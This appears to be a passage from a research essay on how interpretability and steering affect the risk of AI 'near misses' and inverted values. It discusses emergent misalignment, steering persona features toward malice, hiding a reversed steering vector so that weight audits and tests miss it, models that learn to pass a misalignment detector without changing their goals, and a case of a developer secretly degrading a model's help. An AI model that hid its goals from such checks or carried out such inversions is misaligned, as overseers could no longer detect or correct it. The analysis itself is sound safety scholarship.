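The study covers a single model and relies mainly on one dataset. It reproduced emergent misalignment, and Rao and colleagues accept that their findings don't show the effect to be absent. They didn't steer with persona features, so their results don't contradict the evidence that adding and subtracting those features changes behavior. The results mainly weaken the case that a few good examples give lasting protection. Domingues and colleagues warn, citing other research, that some remedies produce models that pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a particular context triggers it.

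### Villains and minimizers

SignFlip accurately represents everything people value and works against all of it. The models in these experiments are far from doing this. GPT-4o, when steered with the toxic persona, answered in the style of a comically evil character. A steered Gemma 2 model wrote "One world, one people, all worshipping me". An emperor who wants worship needs living subjects and might look after their health, whereas a system that minimized V would aim for whatever people dread most.

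Bad behaviour also increases unevenly. If training had reversed one central value, we would expect every kind to become more common together. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models that had identical scores on the standard test of emergent misalignment. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts differed by more than 0.20 for at least one behaviour. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make its answers less accurate.

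Rao and colleagues noticed a similar gap. Their model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but its responses to a standard set of harmful requests did not change much. A system whose goal was to cause harm would presumably have complied with those requests.

A sign flip also leaves a system's skill intact, while training on bad examples often reduces it. In Domingues and colleagues' study, all eight models gave coherent answers less often after such training, though only slightly less often in the newest two. Ministral, which shifted the most, also scored 6.7 percentage points lower on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may just be incompetence.

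These tests mostly measure short answers to single questions, so they are weak evidence about lasting goals. None of these studies found a general representation of human values and reversed it, and doing so may take more than subtracting the representation. When Sun and Zhang subtracted a representation of altruism from a model, for example, the model didn't reliably become selfish.

But an AI could be a disastrous near miss without being a perfect minimizer. A powerful agent that consistently played a sadist could cause enormous suffering with only a rough idea of what people value. Current models that play villains are inconsistent and obvious about it, but a more capable model might be more consistent and less obvious.

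### What interpretability adds

An instruction can make a model's answers more evil than harmful training does. Li and colleagues told four models to act evil, then rated how evil their answers to about 2,000 ordinary prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 49.9, compared with 27.7 for the same models after training on insecure code. An instruction requires no training, but it affects only the conversations that include it and is visible to anyone who can read the prompt.

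Training has a lasting effect and requires no knowledge of the model's internals. In 2019, OpenAI's team accidentally reversed GPT-2's reward, and someone could have done the same deliberately.

Reversal is possible without interpretability, so the tools mostly add finer control. Someone who knows which feature to use can steer the model without further training, and the effect is immediate. They can vary the strength of the steering or apply it only in some conversations. They can also choose the kind of misconduct to some extent. On the same prompt, the three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced megalomania, rigid pronouncements about gender, and calls for mass mobilization.

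This kind of attack can require few resources. Vetter and colleagues used only public models and autoencoders. If a model has no public autoencoder, an attacker would have to train one or build a direction from examples, as researchers do for persona vectors.

How easily the reversal can be hidden may matter more than how much it costs. Steering doesn't change the weights, so an auditor who examined a stored copy of the model would find nothing wrong. Narrow training is easier to discover because it often leaves traces like those Minder and colleagues read from activations.

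Control over single values is still imprecise, so an attacker would face the same side effects of steering as a developer. Reversing one value while leaving everything else intact would be at least as hard as repairing one.

Vetter and colleagues argue that understanding emergent misalignment does more good than harm, since attacks based on training are already public, but they have not released their misaligned models for general use. Their argument is convincing for Llama and Qwen, where steering caused no more misalignment than training did. It is weaker for Gemma 3, where steering a single feature caused nearly twice as much misalignment as the most harmful training.

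### Who could carry out an inversion

Steering requires access to a model's activations while it runs, which most users don't have. The table shows which methods different people can typically use.

| Person | Instructions | Training | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot user | Yes | No | No |
| Customer of a developer's training service | Yes | Yes, for a custom version | No |
| User of an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
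| Thief of a closed model's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nearly everyone who can steer a model can also train it, so interpretability gives these people another way to reverse its values but doesn't give many new people the ability to do so. One possible exception is an engineer or intruder who can change the software that runs a model but can't start a training run. Adding a list of numbers to the model's activations might be the only way such a person could change its values.

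Wang and colleagues warn that customers of a training service could make a model misaligned without steering it, by deliberately supplying bad data. They also warn that wrong but innocent-looking data might get past the developer's checks. Someone who slipped bad examples into the developer's own training data could affect the version that everybody uses.

Theft is a serious possibility for the most capable closed models. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic accepts that a determined, sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though it didn't think states were making this a priority. A thief who took only the weights would still have to build interpretability tools for them, and might find it easier to reverse the model's values through training.

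The scale of the harm depends on which copy of a model somebody reverses. A reversed open-weight model on a home computer can hurt the people it reaches, but it won't cause anything close to an s-risk unless it is extremely powerful. The developer's staff get access to the most powerful systems first, and they can change the copy that millions of people rely on. Few of them would want to reverse its values, but one person with the right access might be able to do it if nobody else has to approve the change.

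### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would alter a deployed model in some conversations without telling the users. Anthropic wanted to make the model less useful for one purpose, which is different from reversing its values, but the case shows how a developer could change a model without users knowing.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, the system card described new safeguards against requests for help with building frontier language models. Fable would keep answering these requests, but less effectively, and Anthropic wrote that users wouldn't be able to see the safeguards. The original passage, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog the next day (Willison, 2026), listed rewriting the user's prompt, steering vectors and a small amount of extra training as possible methods. By contrast, Fable would visibly hand over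 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for dangerous requests about biology or cybersecurity.

The company estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might not take comparable precautions. It kept the safeguards secret partly because users who can see when a safeguard is triggered can reword their requests until one gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to block more harmless requests to be equally effective.

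Many researchers were furious, and within 48 hours Anthropic changed the policy. It told *Wired* that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized, as Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Requests about frontier development would now visibly go to Opus 4.8 as well.

The revised card replaces the original passage and records the change in its list of changes. A section on the model's welfare confirms that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Neither passage specifies which of the listed methods Anthropic used. The episode therefore shows that Anthropic was willing to steer a model without telling the user, but it doesn't prove that the company steered anyone's conversation.

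The welfare section also says that early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures, accompanied by apparent distress in the model. Anthropic reports that the version it launched didn't increase apparent distress. Even a developer with full access to its own model had trouble weakening one ability without disturbing others.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Mowshowitz understands why Anthropic wanted a narrow safeguard but thinks the secrecy was a serious mistake. If 0.03% of requests trigger a hidden change, far more users will wonder whether one caused an odd answer. Many critics were sure that the true figure was higher, and they had no way to check. But Mowshowitz points out that every AI company shapes its models' answers in ways users can't see, so the objection can't be to invisible influence itself.

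The same arrangement could hide a reversed value. A classifier would pick out certain users or subjects, and the software would add a direction to the model's activations only for those. An audit of the weights before release would miss this, as would tests of the deployed model that never triggered the classifier. An auditor would need to inspect the software that runs the model and a reliable record of every change it makes to the activations. In Fable's case, outsiders learned of the hidden safeguards because Anthropic described them in a 319-page system card.

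## Whether better reading and editing lower or raise near-miss risk

Developers can stop a near miss before release by reading a model's values, but they can also create one by editing them. Which effect matters more depends partly on whether bringing an AI closer to human values makes extreme suffering more or less likely, a question that predates interpretability tools.

### Tomasik's curve

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve in economics. A government collects no income tax at a rate of 0%, and none at 100% either, because nobody would work. Revenue peaks in between, so raising the rate can increase or decrease it.

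His argument about AI follows the same pattern. A near miss can happen only if an AI's goals refer to human values. With no alignment research, near-miss risk will be about zero because powerful AIs will pursue something like paperclips, and with perfect research it will be zero because they will have exactly the right values. In between, some attempts will almost succeed, so the risk has to rise and then fall as research improves. Whether a little more research raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the peak humanity is on.

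Well-meant concern can backfire in the same way among people. In one Buddhist tradition, people buy captive animals to set them free, and Tomasik cites a report of hunters who waited to recapture released birds and resell them. This trade wouldn't exist if nobody cared about animals. He presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes, but he doubts that the same must be true of a powerful AI's concern for suffering.

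The left end of the curve describes current AI poorly, because a language model learns what people value from its training text before anyone tries to align it, and no company could sell an assistant that ignored its users' wishes. The right end does not account for malice, because a developer who could give an AI exactly the value function V could also give it −V. Perfect methods would therefore prevent accidents but not deliberate reversals.

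The curve also represents alignment research as a single quantity. Better methods for teaching an AI human values would move it along the curve, a reliable test for reversed signs could lower the whole curve, and a tool that made values easier to reverse could raise it. Interpretability might do all three. Tomasik thinks that research aimed specifically at avoiding near misses would probably help more than changing the total amount of alignment research. He adds that the curve leaves out suffering from sources other than near misses, so its lowest points aren't necessarily the safest.

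### A one-in-a-million threshold

How likely would an inversion have to be before it mattered? Tomasik offers a rough calculation. Call the greatest amount of suffering that the reachable universe could contain 1, and suppose that the future will contain 10⁻⁶, or a millionth of that, if nobody gives an AI the goal of preventing suffering. Now suppose that somebody does. With probability p the sign flips and the AI creates as much suffering as possible, and otherwise, to be generous, it prevents all suffering. The expected amount is then

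(p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 0) = p

So the goal does more harm than good if p is greater than one in a million.

The threshold is so low because far more suffering could be added than removed. Somebody who wants to fill the universe with happiness has much less to fear from a flipped sign, because a universe without AI-made happiness has very little happiness to lose.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs, which Tomasik chose only for illustration. If the default future contains an amount d and an inversion would produce an amount s, the threshold is

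p > d ÷ s

An AI that played a sadist but had only a rough idea of what people dread might produce a thousandth of the maximum suffering. That would raise the threshold from one in a million to one in a thousand. If the default future also contained a hundred times more suffering than Tomasik supposed, the threshold would be one in ten.

Tomasik is unsure whether near-miss risk makes concern for suffering harmful overall. He suspects that such concern does a lot of good among people who can research these questions, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI.

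With his original inputs, tiny changes in p have large effects on expected suffering. Suppose p is three in a million when developers can't read or edit an AI's values. If audits lower it to two in a million, they prevent as much expected suffering as the entire default future contains. If steering software raises it to four in a million, it adds that same amount. Nobody can measure probabilities this small for an AI that doesn't exist yet, which is one reason to look for designs in which a flipped sign wouldn't lead to torment.

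### Hyperexistential separation

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an AI producing an outcome worse than killing everyone quickly and filling the universe with paperclips. He proposes hyperexistential separation, the principle of keeping an AI's design far from any design that would produce such an outcome. "Far" means that a lot would have to go wrong to turn one design into the other. An AI that contains a complete, exact specification of human values, V, breaks this rule even if it works perfectly, because a single flipped sign would make it maximize −V.

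Extortion is another reason for the rule. A rival seeking concessions from an AI that cares about V would do best to threaten to bring about the outcome V ranks lowest, and it might carry out the threat. If the rival could read V from the AI's activations, it would know exactly what to threaten.

One possible fix is to give the AI something harmless to rank as the worst possible event. Yudkowsky considers a utility function U = V + W, where W gives that rank to a piece of paper with a particular meaningless number written on it.

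| Outcome | V | W | U = V + W | After a sign flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing world | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| World of torment | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Universe full of the papers | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

If the sign of this AI's utility function were flipped, it would fill the universe with paper, which would be a catastrophe but no worse than filling it with paperclips. Similarly, someone trying to extort the AI would threaten to write the number down instead of torturing anyone.

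Yudkowsky argues that the decoy, W, wouldn't survive because the AI would have a reason to delete it. Nobody would write that number on paper if it weren't in U, so an AI that wants to prevent such papers can build a successor without W. The successor's utility function would then be V alone, and flipping its sign would be disastrous.

He suggests choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it. Designers would also have to weight W carefully. If W counts for too much, the AI neglects V and puts all its resources into preventing a trivial event. If it counts for too little, the flipped AI might prefer torment to the decoy.

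Yudkowsky prefers to leave fates worse than death out of the AI's goals. He has in mind an early AI that carries out limited tasks and avoids side effects its operators haven't approved. Such an AI doesn't need a ranking of everything people care about. If it learns from labelled examples, people can give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". If the flourishing world scores 100 and the empty world and the world of torment both score 0, a sign flip changes the scores to −100, 0 and 0. The flipped AI would still destroy the flourishing world, but it would have no reason to prefer torment to emptiness.

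The principle isn't meant to prevent ordinary extinction. According to Yudkowsky, any AI powerful enough to save the world is inevitably close to one that could destroy it, much as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 is close to one that gives −34. Engineers can only try to prevent the error. Fates worse than death are a much smaller target, so designers have a realistic chance of staying well away from them.

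Leaving suffering out of an AI's goals can make distortions worse, though. Tomasik points out that an AI that valued only happiness would be safer in SignFlip, because the reverse of its goal is the absence of happiness. But it would still want to fill the universe with happy minds, as in MisconfiguredMinds, and if those minds turned out to be depressed, its goals would give it no reason to relieve their misery. An AI that cared only about preventing suffering would have no reason to create happy minds, but it would be catastrophic in SignFlip. Yudkowsky's limited AI avoids this choice because its task doesn't involve filling the universe with anything.

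### What language models already know

Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, before companies trained chatbots on a large part of the internet. Current models are trained on descriptions of torture chambers, burn wards and the hells of several religions, and can easily infer from them what people would consider worse than death.

Removing these subjects from the training text probably wouldn't help for long. Nate Soares makes a related argument in *Truth and Advantage* about an AI whose developers train it not to notice that the Earth is round. Once in use, it will come across some sign of the truth, unless its developers have badly crippled its ability to understand the world. Similarly, an AI that knew some neurology and history could work out what torture is.

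So developers can't keep the knowledge out, but they can limit how it connects to what the system pursues. Suppose a company has a good probe for distress in users and trains its assistant with the reward

reward = helpfulness − 5 × distress

If someone changes the minus sign to a plus, training will produce an assistant that upsets people. Suppose the company instead uses the probe only as an alarm that pauses a conversation when the reading rises above 3. If someone reverses the alarm, it will pause conversations with contented users instead of distressed ones, but it won't give the assistant any reason to cause distress.

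Reading a value doesn't have to bring a system closer to that value's inverse, but steering often does, because a single sign error can reverse the steering and an inverted vector already has the wrong sign.

A language model cannot be fully separated from hyperexistential risk in any case. A model that can write a convincing sadist has much of what it would need to act like one, and emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can bring out characters of this kind. But some models can still be further from the risk than others, and developers could measure how far. They could train sealed-off copies of a model on more and more bad examples and record how many it takes to make the model cruel, as opposed to unhelpful or indifferent. A model that turned cruel after 600 examples would be closer to the risk than one that needed 60,000.

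### The dartboard

Yudkowsky's principle implies that nobody should give an early AI the goal of learning all human values, because an AI that can identify everything people want can also identify what they most dread. This raises the question of whether ordinary alignment research is dangerous. Michael St Jules (2021) asked a broader version of that question in the online discussion *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* One of his worries was that safety work could increase suffering by making extinction less likely. An AI that killed everyone and had no interest in minds might leave nobody to suffer, while a surviving civilization could spread suffering to other stars.

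Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that an AI might try to do what people want, something vaguely and weirdly related to it, or something random. He thinks random goals are unlikely even if nobody works on AI safety, because every developer wants an AI that does what the developer wants, and the obvious training methods are good enough to produce vaguely related goals, though not the right ones. If the realistic alternatives are vaguely related goals and the right ones, better alignment is an improvement.

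Byrnes compares this to throwing darts. The bullseye has a very high score, some other parts of the board have terrible scores, and a dart that misses the board scores nothing. He expects darts to hit the board by default, in which case better aim brings them closer to the bullseye. If most darts missed the board, slightly better aim could do harm by moving some into the terrible areas.

He limits the claim to the kind of AI he considers most likely. He says an AI with a different design could end up with a random goal, such as wanting everything in its field of view to be white, even after reasonable efforts to prevent it. Language models seem to fit his view of the most likely kind, though knowing human concepts isn't the same as having goals that refer to them.

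Goals lie on a continuum from random to right, and if better alignment can raise s-risk when goals are nearly random, St Jules sees no reason why it would stop doing so when they are nearly right. An AI closer to human values might be more interested in creating sentient beings and might have more to lose in conflicts with other AIs.

Their disagreement is partly about where the terrible areas are on the board. In this invented example, the worst area is a narrow ring around the bullseye.

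| Where the dart lands | Score | Poor aim | Better aim | Excellent aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye | 100 | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Ring around the bullseye | −10,000 | 2% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Rest of the board | −10 | 88% | 46% | 4.5% |
| Average score | | −199 | −355 | 45 |

Every dart hits the board, as Byrnes expects, yet improving poor aim lowers the average score. If the terrible area were at the edge, better aim would help from the start. Inversions like SignFlip belong in the ring because they require an accurate V, while many distortions would land further out. Interpretability might also provide a chance to see where a dart has landed before the score counts, which the dartboard leaves out.

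Byrnes accepts that an AI with the full range of human values would have two sources of s-risk that other AIs lack, sign flips and threats, but argues that safety research includes asking whether anyone should build such an AI, and may conclude that nobody should. St Jules answers that this question is hard to separate in practice from learning how to build one, since research on teaching values to AIs could help someone build a dangerous AI whatever the researchers recommend.

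They also disagree about how to act under so much uncertainty. Byrnes imagines two equally skilled teams that have an hour to prepare for a complicated new board game. One studies the rulebook while the other throws it away and watches television. The first team has no feedback and may come up with bad ideas, but he would still bet on it. St Jules thinks the possible harms could be about as large as the benefits, and sees no good way to compare them. Learning about sign flips changed what he does but also left him less sure about almost every intervention.

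Byrnes and St Jules both accept that some technical research helps on some plausible views and does no harm on any, and that other research could do harm. The crux they eventually identified is how much technical safety work belongs to the first group. Byrnes thinks most of it does, while St Jules thinks very little does.

Some interpretability research is almost harmless, such as a program that checks training code for a reversed reward. But a published method for reversing one value without disturbing any others would be as useful for causing inversions as for repairing them.

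### Sadism and spite

Researchers can also try to make failures less terrible without settling whether alignment work lowers s-risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* focuses on traits such as sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness. The organization would prefer a misaligned AI to be indifferent to people, which is in effect a wide miss, rather than malicious.

Strengthening one trait of a persona, such as the toxic persona in GPT-4o, tends to strengthen its other traits, and the agenda relies on this. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, the Center argues that this makes personas useful where direct training fails. For example, to train a model never to cheat, developers would need tasks on which cheating is impossible, which are hard to design. Encouraging the persona of somebody who doesn't cheat might work without such tasks.

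The Center's researchers had earlier studied spite. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines it as wanting, at least in some conditions, to frustrate what others want as an end in itself. Ordinary training could produce spite. Suppose one AI has 5 points in a game, its rival has 6, and the first AI can make a move that loses it 1 point and its rival 3. Training that rewards whichever AI finishes ahead would encourage the move, because the first AI would then lead by 4 to 3, while training that rewards each AI for its own points would discourage it. Macé and colleagues suggest rewarding absolute scores where possible, and removing spiteful examples from the human behaviour that AIs learn to imitate.

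Some spite could develop without showing up in training. Two AIs might learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. If neither betrays the other, the punishment never happens, so training never corrects a punishment that is too harsh. An auditor who only watched them play would see only cooperation.

Macé and colleagues think reducing spite is only moderately more likely to do good than harm. An aligned AI that seemed less spiteful might get worse deals from its competitors, although the researchers expect this effect to be small. They also don't know how reliably anyone can influence the goals of an AI whose alignment has failed. They say habits learned early might become lasting goals, in which case discouraging spite early would help, but only if researchers could predict which habits would last. In 2023 they said they would consider using interpretability to study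 spite if suitable tools became available. Persona vectors are a start, but the same vector can be used to increase malice or reduce it.

Buhler (2025), in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, separates spite, which concerns others' wishes, from sadism, which he defines as wanting there to be more suffering for its own sake, at least in some contexts. The distinction matters because an AI may need some spite to keep others from bullying it, whereas sadism has no such use. He suggests that one sign of sadism without spite is a lack of interest in harming things that have preferences but can't feel. An auditor could adapt this into a test by giving a model the chance to thwart a simple program that the model believes has goals but no feelings. A spiteful model might take the chance, but a purely sadistic one would have no reason to. The auditor could then separately weaken the model's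 representations of its victim's pain and its victim's wishes to see which one its choices depend on.

Buhler worries that even studying sadism could spread the idea. Any agent creating astronomical suffering on purpose seems very unlikely by default, so drawing attention to the possibility could make it more likely. Reducing sadism could also raise s-risk indirectly. For instance, if sadistic agents are less likely to keep control of the future, making agents less sadistic could let more of them survive, which creates more potential for conflict.

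The Center acknowledges that its approach is a bet on early powerful AIs resembling current ones. A perfectly rational AI would do whatever its goals and beliefs implied, so its persona might make no difference. The approach is also much better suited to inversions than to distortions. For example, the AI in MisconfiguredMinds fills the universe with misery while trying to be kind, and it isn't sadistic or spiteful.

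### The sceptical case

In 2023, sceptics argued that almost anything a safety researcher might want to do with interpretability was easier to do another way. Testers could find out whether a model deceives people by trying to provoke it into deceiving them, or by building and studying small deceptive models. They could follow a model's plans by reading the reasoning it writes down, and companies could favour designs that reason in plain English.

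The sceptics also doubted that a list of a model's features could show that it was safe. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a system that tries to shoot people or to one that screens luggage. And a model with bad intentions may not be thinking about them when someone inspects it. A cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle, and an AI might similarly have no plan for seizing power until it got the chance. A distorted notion of a happy mind could likewise go undetected until the AI was able to build minds.

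Parts of this case have weakened. One critic later conceded that sparse autoencoders and steering had worked better than expected, and that interpretability had probably done little to make AI more capable. But the critic still couldn't name a task on which interpretability beat simpler methods in a full-sized model. AuditBench supports that doubt, since its best tools were all black-box. However, the sceptics relied heavily on models' written reasoning, which has become harder to trust in some recent models.

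Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two sides. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he says he doesn't expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable safety checks for superintelligent AI, with or without interpretability. He recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he reported that his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models thoroughly to working on practical problems where it could measure progress.

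The sceptical case about near misses applies to both the benefits and the dangers of interpretability. If ordinary testing finds bad values about as well as interpretability does, reading values adds little benefit. Editing may also add little danger, because people can already reverse values by ordinary training. The sceptical case is weakest for inversion, since an AI with inverted values could give a tester all the right answers.

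Some of the danger depends on what researchers publish. Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, worry that understanding AI makes it easier to build more powerful AI. They consider research on an AI's values much safer than research on its plans, because knowledge of its plans could help make it a better planner. For near misses, research on values may be the more dangerous of the two, since someone who wants to reverse a value needs to know how the model represents it. One of their suggestions is to share sensitive results only with selected people. This would suit precise methods for editing values better than it would suit tests, which do more good the more developers use them.

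### What a detector leaves behind

Even a good detector can worsen the mix of faults by leaving a higher proportion of near misses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers build 1,000 AI systems, of which 800 are sound, 150 are wide misses and 50 are near misses. A detector catches 90% of the wide misses, because a goal like making paperclips looks strange next to human values. It catches only 40% of the near misses, because they contain most of the right concepts, and it never raises a false alarm.

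| | Before | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide misses | 150 | 135 | 15 |
| Near misses | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| All faulty systems | 200 | 155 | 45 |
| Near misses as a share of faulty systems | 25% | 13% | 67% |

The detector has helped, because there are 20 fewer near misses. The rise in near misses' share of the remaining faults, from 25% to 67%, does no harm in itself, but a fault that gets through is now more likely to be the kind that could be worse than extinction. A developer who noticed only that faults had fallen by more than three quarters would be too confident, because most of the near misses remain. All 20 of the near misses it caught may also have been distortions, in which case the detector has done nothing about inversions.

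*Calibrating alignment evals* makes a related point about a test's sensitivity, the share of faulty models it catches. A 97% pass rate means much less if the test's sensitivity is 60% than if it is 99%. In the example, the detector's sensitivity is 77.5% for faults in general and 40% for near misses, and a developer worried about s-risks needs the near-miss figure. To measure sensitivity to inversions, researchers would need model organisms with inverted values, which existing test sets lack.

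The developers then have to decide what to do with the 155 systems they caught. If they retrain them and more than 20 (only 13%) become near misses that the detector fails to catch, there will be more than 50 near misses in total, and by this measure the world would have been better off without the detector.

Whether they cross that line depends on how they retrain. Suppose they discard each faulty system and start again, with the same odds as before, until the new system passes. Of the original systems that passed, 30 out of 845 were near misses, or about 3.6%. The 155 replacements would therefore include five or six near misses, bringing the total to about 36, which is still well below 50.

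Now suppose they keep the faulty systems and train them until the detector no longer flags any. The 20 near misses they caught might learn to pass without changing their goals, which would bring the total number of near misses back to 50. Training also pushes the 135 wide misses towards human values, and if one in ten became an undetected near miss, the total would rise to 63 or 64.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (mattmacdermott, 2025) makes the general argument with a simpler example. Suppose that only 10 of every 100 models are aligned, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. Then 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a developer who discards every failure and starts again gets an aligned model half the time. If she instead penalizes models during training for failing the test, and a small change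 is enough for a misaligned model to pass, she will probably get an aligned model only about 10% of the time, the same as with no test.

This example shows the difference. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by translates the sentence with ChatGPT.

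A commenter on the post observed that starting afresh helps less if the new attempts share the old ones' faults. If a developer's training data give a distorted picture of a happy mind, every system she trains on those data may inherit the distortion, and repeated attempts will mainly select for systems in which the detector misses it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* also disputes any blanket rule against training on such measures. Some are better kept for testing and others are more useful in training, but training on any of them reduces a developer's ability to measure alignment independently.

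Editing the systems she caught would be quicker than retraining them, but it depends on a correct diagnosis. Reversing the sign of a value could repair a system in which that value is inverted. If the value is distorted but has the right sign, the same edit could turn a flawed attempt at kindness into cruelty.

Developers could also build a detector for the worst faults instead of for faults in general, in keeping with the Center on Long-Term Risk's priorities. If it caught 90% of near misses but only 40% of wide misses, it would leave 5 near misses and 90 wide misses, compared with 30 and 15 for the original detector. It would leave more faults in total, 95 against 45, and be worse for anyone mainly concerned with extinction, but it would leave a sixth as many near misses. Using both detectors would leave 3 near misses and 9 wide misses if their errors were independent, but two detectors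 that read the same concept directions would probably miss many of the same systems.
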